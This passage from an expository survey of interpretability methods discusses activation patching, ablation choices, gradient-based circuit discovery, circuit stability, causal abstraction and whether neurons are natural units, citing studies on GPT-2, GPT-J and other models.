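Faster methods estimate the effect of each swap from gradients, and they can miss both causes. Chen and colleagues built a small model of OR from 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the function from the integrated gradients example. This function is flat when both causes are active.

Their remedy is to search in both directions and compare the results. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. A link in a simple chain would also count as additive, since their definition allows a single input. They tried this on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including one where the model must supply "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

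To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component and repeated this 30 times per component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one.

The circuits also became more consistent when the search used both directions instead of noising alone. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. The table shows how much the average count fell on the Mary and John task.

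| Search method | 100 connections | 1,000 connections | 5,000 connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (tests connections one by one) | 3.4 | 21.8 | 127 |
| EAP (estimates effects from gradients) | 0.6 | 4.7 | 14.5 |
| EdgePruning (learns which connections to keep) | 8.4 | 89.6 | 509.5 |

Some evidence suggests that the labels describe the network itself. Earlier researchers had worked out what many of the heads do in this task. The OR connections into a component almost always came from heads with the same function, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. For example, one kind of head, which continues repeated patterns, needed input both from heads that detect repeated words and from heads that look at the previous word.

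The proportions are less trustworthy, and it is too early to say what share of GPT-2's connections are of each type. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three types, while EdgePruning found far more additive connections. The labels also depend on the two searches returning circuits of about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, many additive connections are labeled AND.

Mueller also recommends testing in both directions, but noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown fully redundant causes acting at the same time in a large language model. Causes in neural networks usually add together, so each has a visible effect. The results from GPT-2 small partly fit this, since additive connections contributed the most to the output.

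### Several mediators

The number of ways to divide an effect grows quickly with the number of mediators. If X affects M₁ and M₂, and M₁ also affects M₂, there are four routes from X to Y: through M₁ alone, through M₂ alone, through both, and through neither. We can switch these routes from their old values to their new ones in any order, and each order credits the interactions differently. Daniel and colleagues count 4! = 24 decompositions that add up to the total effect. If neither mediator affects the other, there are three routes and six decompositions. With three mediators in a fixed order, there are eight routes, and the same reasoning gives 8! = 40,320 decompositions.

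Daniel and colleagues suggest summarizing the 24 decompositions by averaging them. This amounts to the Shapley calculation from the previous section, with routes in place of pixels, and it has a similar weakness. The average treats the routes evenly, but Daniel and colleagues know of no intuitive interpretation of it when there are two or more mediators.

The decompositions do not always differ much. In data on 1,275 Russian men, Daniel and colleagues estimated that heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by 7.63 mmHg. They considered two mediators, body mass index and a liver enzyme called GGT. Depending on the decomposition, the effect through GGT alone was between 2.85 and 3.10 mmHg, and the direct effect was between 5.07 and 5.25 mmHg. The ranges were narrow because the interactions were weak.

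But to define these effects, they had to assume that body mass affects the enzyme and not the reverse. A transformer's architecture determines some of the causal order. For example, attention heads in the same layer cannot affect each other during that layer's computation. To learn whether an earlier component influenced a later one on a given prompt, researchers still have to patch the earlier component and see whether the later one changes. If the analyst has grouped units from several layers, as with the "Texas" units in layers 5 and 15, there may be no correct order to assume.

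### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues also used causal tracing to decide where to edit a model. Their editing method, ROME, replaces one fact with another by changing the weights of a single MLP layer. It seems natural to expect an edit to work best where they locate the fact by tracing.

Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits that model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Using both raised the figure only to 94.8%.

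One reason for caution is that ROME almost always worked, which left little variation in success for tracing to explain. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But tracing did hardly any better with other editing methods or with other goals, such as erasing a fact. It helped most when the editing task closely resembled tracing, with noise on the subject and the correct answer as the target, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

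Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where restoring information is enough to bring back the answer, while editing shows where a change can override the answer. A strong enough change may do that in many places. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do".

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) re-examined earlier work that had picked out 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B as where it represents truthfulness. With the original editing method, changing those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and changing random heads did much less. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set. Editing the chosen heads worked about as well as adjusting all the heads, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as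 well. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone was enough.

A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model normally performs the computation at that location. This is less of a problem for activation patching, which inserts values the network produced on another prompt, whereas a trained edit can introduce a signal the network never uses. But denoising still shows only that an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and the network may have other ways to reach it.

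Tracing seems more useful for finding a general region. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which use the text on both sides of a masked word. In both kinds, tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Edits to the diffusion models also worked best at that token, and much worse at tokens after the subject. The best layers to edit overlapped with those found by tracing but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose where to edit by testing different layers.

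## What replaces a removed activation

An activation patch copies a value from another prompt. Researchers also want to know what a network would do without a part, but later layers take that part's output as input, so removing it always means substituting another value. Like the baseline in path attribution, that value can determine which parts look important, and therefore which steps appear in the reported order.

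### Four ways to remove a part

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual replacements and add the last one in this table.

| Ablation | What goes in | What it tests | How it can produce an unnatural state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Whether the output depends on the part being active at all | The part may never be near zero |
| Mean | The part's average over a set of prompts | Whether the output depends on how this prompt differs from the average | The average may be a value that never occurs |
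| Resample | The part's value on another prompt | Whether the output depends on which prompt the value came from | The value may clash with the rest of the run |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well the network could do if the part carried no information about the prompt | Nothing keeps the constant close to natural values |

Replacing an activation with its mean can give later layers a value they have never received. If the activation is always −1 or 1, for example, its mean may be 0. Resampling avoids this by using the activation's value from another input, but it can put a value for Paris into a run where everything else represents Rome. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is also no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for an activation.

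A replacement can therefore do damage by deleting information about the prompt and by inserting misleading information, which Li and Janson call "spoofing". They measured both on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. All four methods delete everything the component carries about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other three to spoofing.

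This reasoning is sound, but the optimal constant can still supply information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. A component may therefore look unimportant under optimal ablation even though it does something the task requires.

### Twelve neurons that passed the usual controls

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a group of neurons for which zeroing and resampling give opposite results. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm", and measured the margin, which is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the other one.

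Yavuz chose 12 neurons from two of the model's layers: the six that lowered the margin most when zeroed, and the next six according to a gradient estimate. Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

| Intervention | Drop in margin |
|---|---|
| Zero the 12 neurons | 27% |
| Zero 12 random neurons from the same layers | 0% |
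| Use the 12 neurons' values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Use their values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Use their average over other capital questions | 0% |

Zeroing made the group look like a clear discovery. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effects (R² = 0.99), and no pair interacted noticeably. When Yavuz rephrased the questions, the subsets kept almost the same ranking, with correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

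Yet the neurons' activations barely changed from one question to another. Their median size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. Zeroing them removed a steady signal that the answer depended on, while replacing them with values from another question left that signal nearly unchanged.

None of the usual controls could detect this. The chosen neurons did matter more than most, so they passed the comparison with random neurons. The additivity result meant only that their steady contributions summed. The effect also transferred to new questions, as a constant signal's effect should. If the neurons had carried the fact that Paris is the capital of France, zeroing them should have mattered less for a question about Sweden. Choosing neurons by their effect under zeroing also favours those with large, steady activations.

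An analyst could easily have reported that the question affects the answer through these neurons, but zeroing tests only whether the neurons affect the answer. Resampling tests the full path from question to answer because it changes the neurons by as much as a different question would. Here, that change was too small to affect the answer.

The study covers 20 questions and one small model. It does not show that the neurons are useless, or that their activations would stay constant on other kinds of question. In Yavuz's second study, on two-step questions, replacing activations with values from other questions did about as much damage as replacing them with zeros.

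### The same circuit, scored differently

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how much of the network's behaviour remains when they replace everything outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that the choice of replacement can even determine which circuit is correct.

One example is a tiny transformer with weights compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies an attention head with the positions of the characters. These are the same for every prompt, so resampling the connection changes nothing and the connection is left out of the circuit. Zeroing the connection instead removes the positions, so it is counted as part of the circuit.

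Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding methods on this model, and all three seemed to fail. The methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but the researchers compared their results with a "correct" circuit that included the connections needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit needed under resampling for the comparison, and had all three methods score connections, every method recovered it perfectly.

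They also retested a well-known circuit for the Mary and John task, which had originally recovered 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and higher when they replaced individual connections instead of whole attention heads, with a median well over 100% in one version. Even with the method fixed, scores varied widely between prompts, so the average could be good even if the circuit did not match the model on many of them.

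*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) had earlier found that results are similarly sensitive to how researchers corrupt a prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the random noise used in causal tracing gave a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, which had seemed to show where the model recalls facts. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another real one instead of adding noise, the peak largely disappeared. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a replaced subject.

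Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise disrupts the network's normal operation. On normal Mary and John prompts, the heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". With noise, their attention to the two names was 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that direct them brought back the model's full preference for the correct name after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping in real words instead of adding noise, though they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, the word swap also gave the sharper peak.

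The result also depends on how researchers measure the output. If corruption has already cut the probability of "Mary" to 0.03, a head that suppresses "Mary" can lower it by at most 0.03 more. Researchers missed one such head when they measured probability, but found it when they measured the difference between the scores for the two names.

Later work confirms that the choice of replacement matters, but it does not support a fixed ranking from lenient to harsh. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), running a circuit alone preserved 33% of predictions when zeros replaced everything else and 3% when resampled values did. Zeroing made the circuit look better because it also removed parts that worked against the answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that zeroing was harsher than mean ablation for circuits made of individual connections. Accuracy was between 0.14 and 0.68 with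 mean ablation, but fell almost to zero with zero ablation in the larger models.

The result also depends on which prompts supply the mean or resampled value. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) first took these values from prompts with various answer labels, then from prompts with the same labels as the prompt under test. With this change, one model's score on its circuit alone fell from +0.49 to −0.28, and a conclusion about another model reversed.

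*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason to prefer replacements close to the original. It proves that the size of the interaction between a patched part and everything that bypasses it is at most the product of three quantities: how far the new prompt moves the part, how far it moves the rest, and how sharply the later computation curves. In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads almost identically when the two prompts differed only by a swap of names (a correlation of 0.919), but much less similarly when the second prompt used three new names (0.509).

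### Estimating patches from gradients

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, so patching each one separately is slow. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all the effects at once. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and record each component's output, z′ᵤ.
2. Run the clean prompt and record the outputs again, zᵤ.
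3. Work backwards from the clean output to find how fast the loss L, a measure of error, changes with the input to each component v. This is the gradient ∇ᵥL.
4. Score the connection from u to v as (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL.

The score is calculated as if the loss changed at a constant rate from the clean value to the corrupted one, but the rate often varies. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with real patches and found only a weak relationship (R² = 0.27), although circuits built from the estimates overlapped heavily with ones researchers had found by hand.

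Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG, borrows from integrated gradients. It blends the two prompts' token representations in m steps and averages the gradient over them:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂zᵥ, for k = 1 to m.

Without subscripts, z and z′ are the token representations of the clean and corrupted prompts. Five steps were enough in practice. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits, though circuits based on real patches were sometimes more faithful than either.

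EAP-IG fixes the problem of flat gradients, but it also changes what the score measures. The table shows the change in output when we corrupt u, as measured by a real patch, alongside each estimate of that change. The EAP-IG estimate uses many small steps.

| Output | Clean → corrupted | Real patch of u | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller of 1 and u | u: 2 → 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| AND: u × v | both: 1 → 0 | −1 | −1 | −1/2 |
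| OR: the smaller of 1 and u + v | both: 1 → 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

In the first row, the output is flat at the clean value, so EAP misses an effect that EAP-IG measures correctly. In the other two rows, a real patch changes u alone, while EAP-IG moves u and v together and splits the credit between them, as integrated gradients did for the product. Moving them together detects both causes in an OR, which noising one at a time would miss. But it gives AND and OR the same score, and the equal split comes from the integration path.

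### How far the circuits move

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much it varies. They first measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 small by actually patching them. A connection's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. When they used EAP's gradient estimates instead, the variation often exceeded the average.

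They then redrew the prompts at random from the same data set 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one. The average overlap was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.80.

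Changing the settings could have a larger effect. For the task of completing a date range with a later year, EAP-IG found a circuit with 28 connections in one version of Llama-3.2-1B. Changing the replacement value and how the search combined scores across prompts produced a circuit with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts.

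The evidence is less clear for the same model's circuits on the Mary and John task. These also overlapped very little in some comparisons, but they disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they may just be poor circuits. Méloux and colleagues add that their measure counts every connection equally, so overlap could be low even if a core of connections is stable and only the weaker ones change. They suggest reporting the overlap under repeated sampling, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for a stable circuit.

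### Activations the network never produces

Even values taken from real prompts can form an unnatural combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose two activations, plotted as a point, always lie within a circle of radius r around their average. Measured from that average, one prompt puts them at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Copying the first activation from the first prompt into the second gives (r, r), which is outside the circle at a distance of about 1.41r.

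A replacement activation that differs from natural ones is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers. But it can also switch on a part of the network that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues built a small network that recognises class A through either of two units, while a third stays silent on every natural input. They took an input from class B and added the average difference between the classes. The network then answered A, but in one of the two cases it did so through the third unit alone.

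Adding a penalty when training an intervention keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones that represent the same values. In a synthetic test, this cut the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without loss of accuracy. The penalty makes hidden routes less likely but cannot guarantee that none remain.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested for such routes by planting them in four language models. The planted routes were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the routes off showed which interventions had relied on them. One method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction in the activations until swapping values along it gives the desired answer. On a task about "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted routes, except when the routes kept every neuron within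 its normal range. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, where the model's own signal was strong, at most 7% did.

Checking whether the altered activation looked natural did not help distinguish genuine successes from successes through a planted route. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance, because altered activations tended to be closer to natural ones when the success came through a planted route.

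Liu and Chen instead rerun the intervention while keeping each later neuron within its normal range for that answer, then measure how much of the model's preference disappears. This test usually identified the planted routes, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. In GPT-2, a training penalty on unnatural downstream activity cut the share of pronoun successes that relied on planted routes from nearly all to under 5%.

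In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. This is somewhat reassuring about patching. However, the test would have missed nearly all the unusual combinations, and the interventions did not include zero ablation.

### If every replacement gave the same answer

If zeroing a part, replacing it with its mean and resampling it all damage the answer, the damage is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of zero, and the answer depends on something that varies between prompts. These tests are not fully independent, however, because the mean and the resampled values often come from the same reference prompts, and both preserve whatever those prompts share. Agreement that a part has no effect is even weaker evidence, because a second cause sufficient to produce the answer could hide the effect of every replacement.

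If zeroing a part affects the answer but resampling it does not, as with Yavuz's neurons and the compiled model's positions, the part probably supplies a standing condition that the answer depends on, without carrying information from this particular prompt to the answer.

Even if zero, mean and resample ablation agreed perfectly, they would not establish the causal order. Suppose A, B and C are all 1. In one network, B copies A and C copies B. In another, A and B are independent and C = A × B. If we replace A with any value r, C becomes r in both networks, and the same happens if we replace B. These methods differ only in the value of r they choose, so none of them can distinguish the two networks by the effect on C. To do that, we have to replace A and look at B, which changes to r in the first network and stays at 1 in the second.

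## Choosing the units: neurons, directions, features or algorithms

An analyst must decide what A and B are before replacing A to see what happens to B. A and B are nodes in a causal graph, and a network's activations can be divided into nodes in many ways. A node could be one neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction across a whole layer. Merging or splitting nodes can add, remove or reverse arrows in the graph.

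A network with three hidden units can show this. Unit s copies the input x. In the next layer, units t and c each copy s, and the output is t + c. When x is 1, all three units are 1. Suppose t is active for Texas, c for capitals, and s for both. An analyst could reasonably group s with t, group it with c, or leave it on its own.

| Grouping | Set Texas to 0 | Set capital to 0 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
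| Texas = {s, t}, capital = {c} | Capital falls to 0 | Texas stays at 1 | Texas → capital |
| Texas = {t}, capital = {s, c} | Capital stays at 1 | Texas falls to 0 | Capital → Texas |
| Texas = {t}, capital = {c}, s separate | Capital stays at 1 | Texas stays at 1 | Neither comes first |

All three graphs are correct, but they differ in what "setting Texas" means. In the first row, it includes setting s. None of the graphs contradicts the wiring order, in which s comes before both t and c.

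### Testing an algorithm against a network

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a particular choice of units matches a particular algorithm. Suppose a network does the same job as the matching circuit, answering "yes" if both pairs of items match or both differ. The test has five steps:

1. Propose an algorithm. Here it is the matching circuit, where B1 and B2 record whether the first and second pairs match.
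2. Map each variable to part of the network, such as B1 to four neurons in the first layer.
3. Run the algorithm on a base input and a source input. Then run it on the base input again, with B1 set to its value from the source, and note the answer.
4. Make the same swap in the network by copying the four neurons' activations from the source run into the base run.
5. Check whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm gave in step 3.

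If both pairs match in the base input, the normal answer is "yes". If the first pair differs in the source input, the swap changes B1 and the algorithm's output becomes "no", so the network's output should too. Step 4 is activation patching, which this literature calls an interchange intervention, except that here the algorithm predicts a specific answer in advance.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The Stanford AI Lab points out that a network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score below 100%, because it may reach its answers differently from the algorithm.

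A variable may not correspond to any set of neurons. Distributed alignment search, which Liu and Chen tested with planted routes, can handle such variables. It learns a rotation that gives the layer new coordinates, then swaps some of them and rotates the result back.

### Many explanations with perfect scores

If only one explanation could achieve a perfect score, that score would identify the network's algorithm. Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and then combine the results. Both methods always give the same answers, through different intermediate steps.

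They first searched for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR without error on their own. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning logic gates to its neurons. On average, about 536 assignments per circuit fitted the activations, which makes 45,543 explanations in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

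As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation did not identify a unique one either.

These counts exaggerate the number of different explanations, because they include the same algorithm in different places and count a large circuit separately from a smaller one inside it. XOR also has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so there is little data to rule explanations out. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, and the same might be true of language models, which use the same weights for many tasks. But it is unclear whether this would outweigh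 the effect of size. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

### Maps that can fit anything

The definition of causal abstraction allows far more complicated maps than rotations. Any reversible function will do, as long as an analyst can use it to redescribe a layer's activations, swap some of the new values and convert the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this much freedom there is always a perfect alignment between a network and any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

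- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, there is some setting of the activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right layers to hold the algorithm's variables in their proper order.
- The network solves the task.

These are fairly mild assumptions for a language model. Sutter and colleagues also prove that the second is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

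Roughly, the theorem works because every input produces different activations. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself by identifying the input from its activations, computing the values of the algorithm's variables, and storing them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map can pick activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires.

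The fourth assumption preserves the wiring order, since a variable in an early layer cannot depend on one in a later layer. But any functional order that fits the wiring can get a perfect score.

Sutter and colleagues trained such maps on the matching task to see whether they can be found in practice. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the network's third layer, which seemed to show where the network keeps its two comparisons. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested a location. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80% on a task with two possible answers.

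The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used the Mary and John task with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size.

However, these maps did not fit one algorithm for the matching task, which stores a full copy of the first item. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, perhaps because the maps were too small. On the Mary and John task, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names missing from the map's training data, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Testing on new names is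 therefore a useful safeguard.

### What justifies linear maps?

The usual reply is to restrict the maps, and most researchers already use linear ones. One reason is that later neurons and attention heads start by taking weighted sums of the activations they receive, so they can read information stored along a direction in a single step. They would have to decode a more complicated representation first. A linear map also has less capacity to solve the task by itself.

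The Pythia results give this some support. In the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose as the model learned the task, while the most complex nonlinear map was almost perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they cannot turn it into a formal argument for linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they too may compute part of the answer.

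Here, "linear" means that combining concepts corresponds to adding their vectors and that a stronger concept corresponds to a longer vector. This requires more than "one concept per direction". According to a discussion in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, most work in the field could handle concepts that need several dimensions, but would have to start over if representations are not linear in this mathematical sense.

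*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both properties using steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated one.

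These vectors could be called artificial, since training searched for exactly this behaviour. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good definition of a natural vector, and that vectors from other methods are no more natural. That is a fair reply, but the experiments show how a model responds to vectors from outside, which may differ from how it uses the ones it produces. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. Linearity is therefore best treated as an assumption to check for each variable.

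### A direction that opens a dormant pathway

Even a map that uses a single direction can give a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It has three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the signal from the input to the output.

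To swap activations along a direction v of length 1, we replace h with h + (v · h′ − v · h)v, where h′ comes from the source run. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so h = (1, 0, 1) and h′ = (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ alone changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. But a swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves h₃ unchanged, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The two runs differ in h₁, and the swap moves part of that difference into h₂, which changes the output. An analyst who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries the signal.

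Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names, first in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant, and then in the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

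| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the model's output by itself. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect. The researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after giving the MLP layer random weights. In the residual stream, the effect hardly depended on such a part.

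This may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit a fact in layers where tracing had not located it. Makelov and colleagues show that in many layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is close to an intervention along one direction, and that the intervention relies heavily on the disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a pathway the model does not normally use for that fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several components contribute to the same signal and a few such shifts together would change the answer.

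Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions would reject h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the small network. Removing the disconnected part of the h₃ direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this shorter direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the output is 1.8 only because the direction was not rescaled to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires. With rescaling, the activations become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The rescaled test would also pass the misleading direction, so we can't tell from the small network whether the test is good.

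Their most important point is that whether a direction counts as misleading depends on the choice of units. Along the supposedly misleading direction, the signal has size x/√2 and the output weight is √2, so that direction contributes exactly x to the output. The remaining parts of h₂ and h₃ contribute −x and x, which cancel. We can therefore describe the network as computing x − x + x, with the "misleading" direction carrying the signal. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden units can reverse the roles.

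They think the distinction is more meaningful in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with other components. They also expect nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components to contain a similar direction, and it would be surprising if all those layers held signals that happened to cancel. This is a good argument, but it relies on treating attention heads and MLP layers as natural units.

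A single attention head can also be too small a unit to reveal a signal. Wu and colleagues looked for the name-order signal in single heads in one layer of GPT-2, and every head scored 0%. Two heads that earlier researchers had identified as responsible scored less than 20% together, while the layer's whole attention output scored about 48%.

### Returning to neurons

The dispute would be easier to settle if networks had natural units. Neurons are the obvious candidate in MLP layers, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no such units, since we could rotate its coordinates and adjust the weights to compensate.

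For several years, most researchers thought neurons were too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Individual neurons often respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons. Researchers therefore trained separate models to extract units that are easier to interpret, including the transcoder features used in circuit tracing.

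Several groups challenged this view in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of learned features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject–verb agreement test. For questions like the one about Dallas, the paper found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps such as going from a city to its state.

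In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that much of the apparent mixing of concepts in neurons comes from a neuron growing from one concept into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The figure depends on how many weak activations to include and what counts as one job.

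Weak activations may matter little, even though they are numerous. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many groups of neurons. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions of neurons, another model could also distinguish passages on which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

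A language model can use many thousands of neurons to process a single token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining one answer may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions, but a readable chain will still leave out most of the active neurons.

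In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and in one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron seems to mix unrelated subjects if we look at its inputs, but it has a single effect on the output. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

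In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but better than keyword search.

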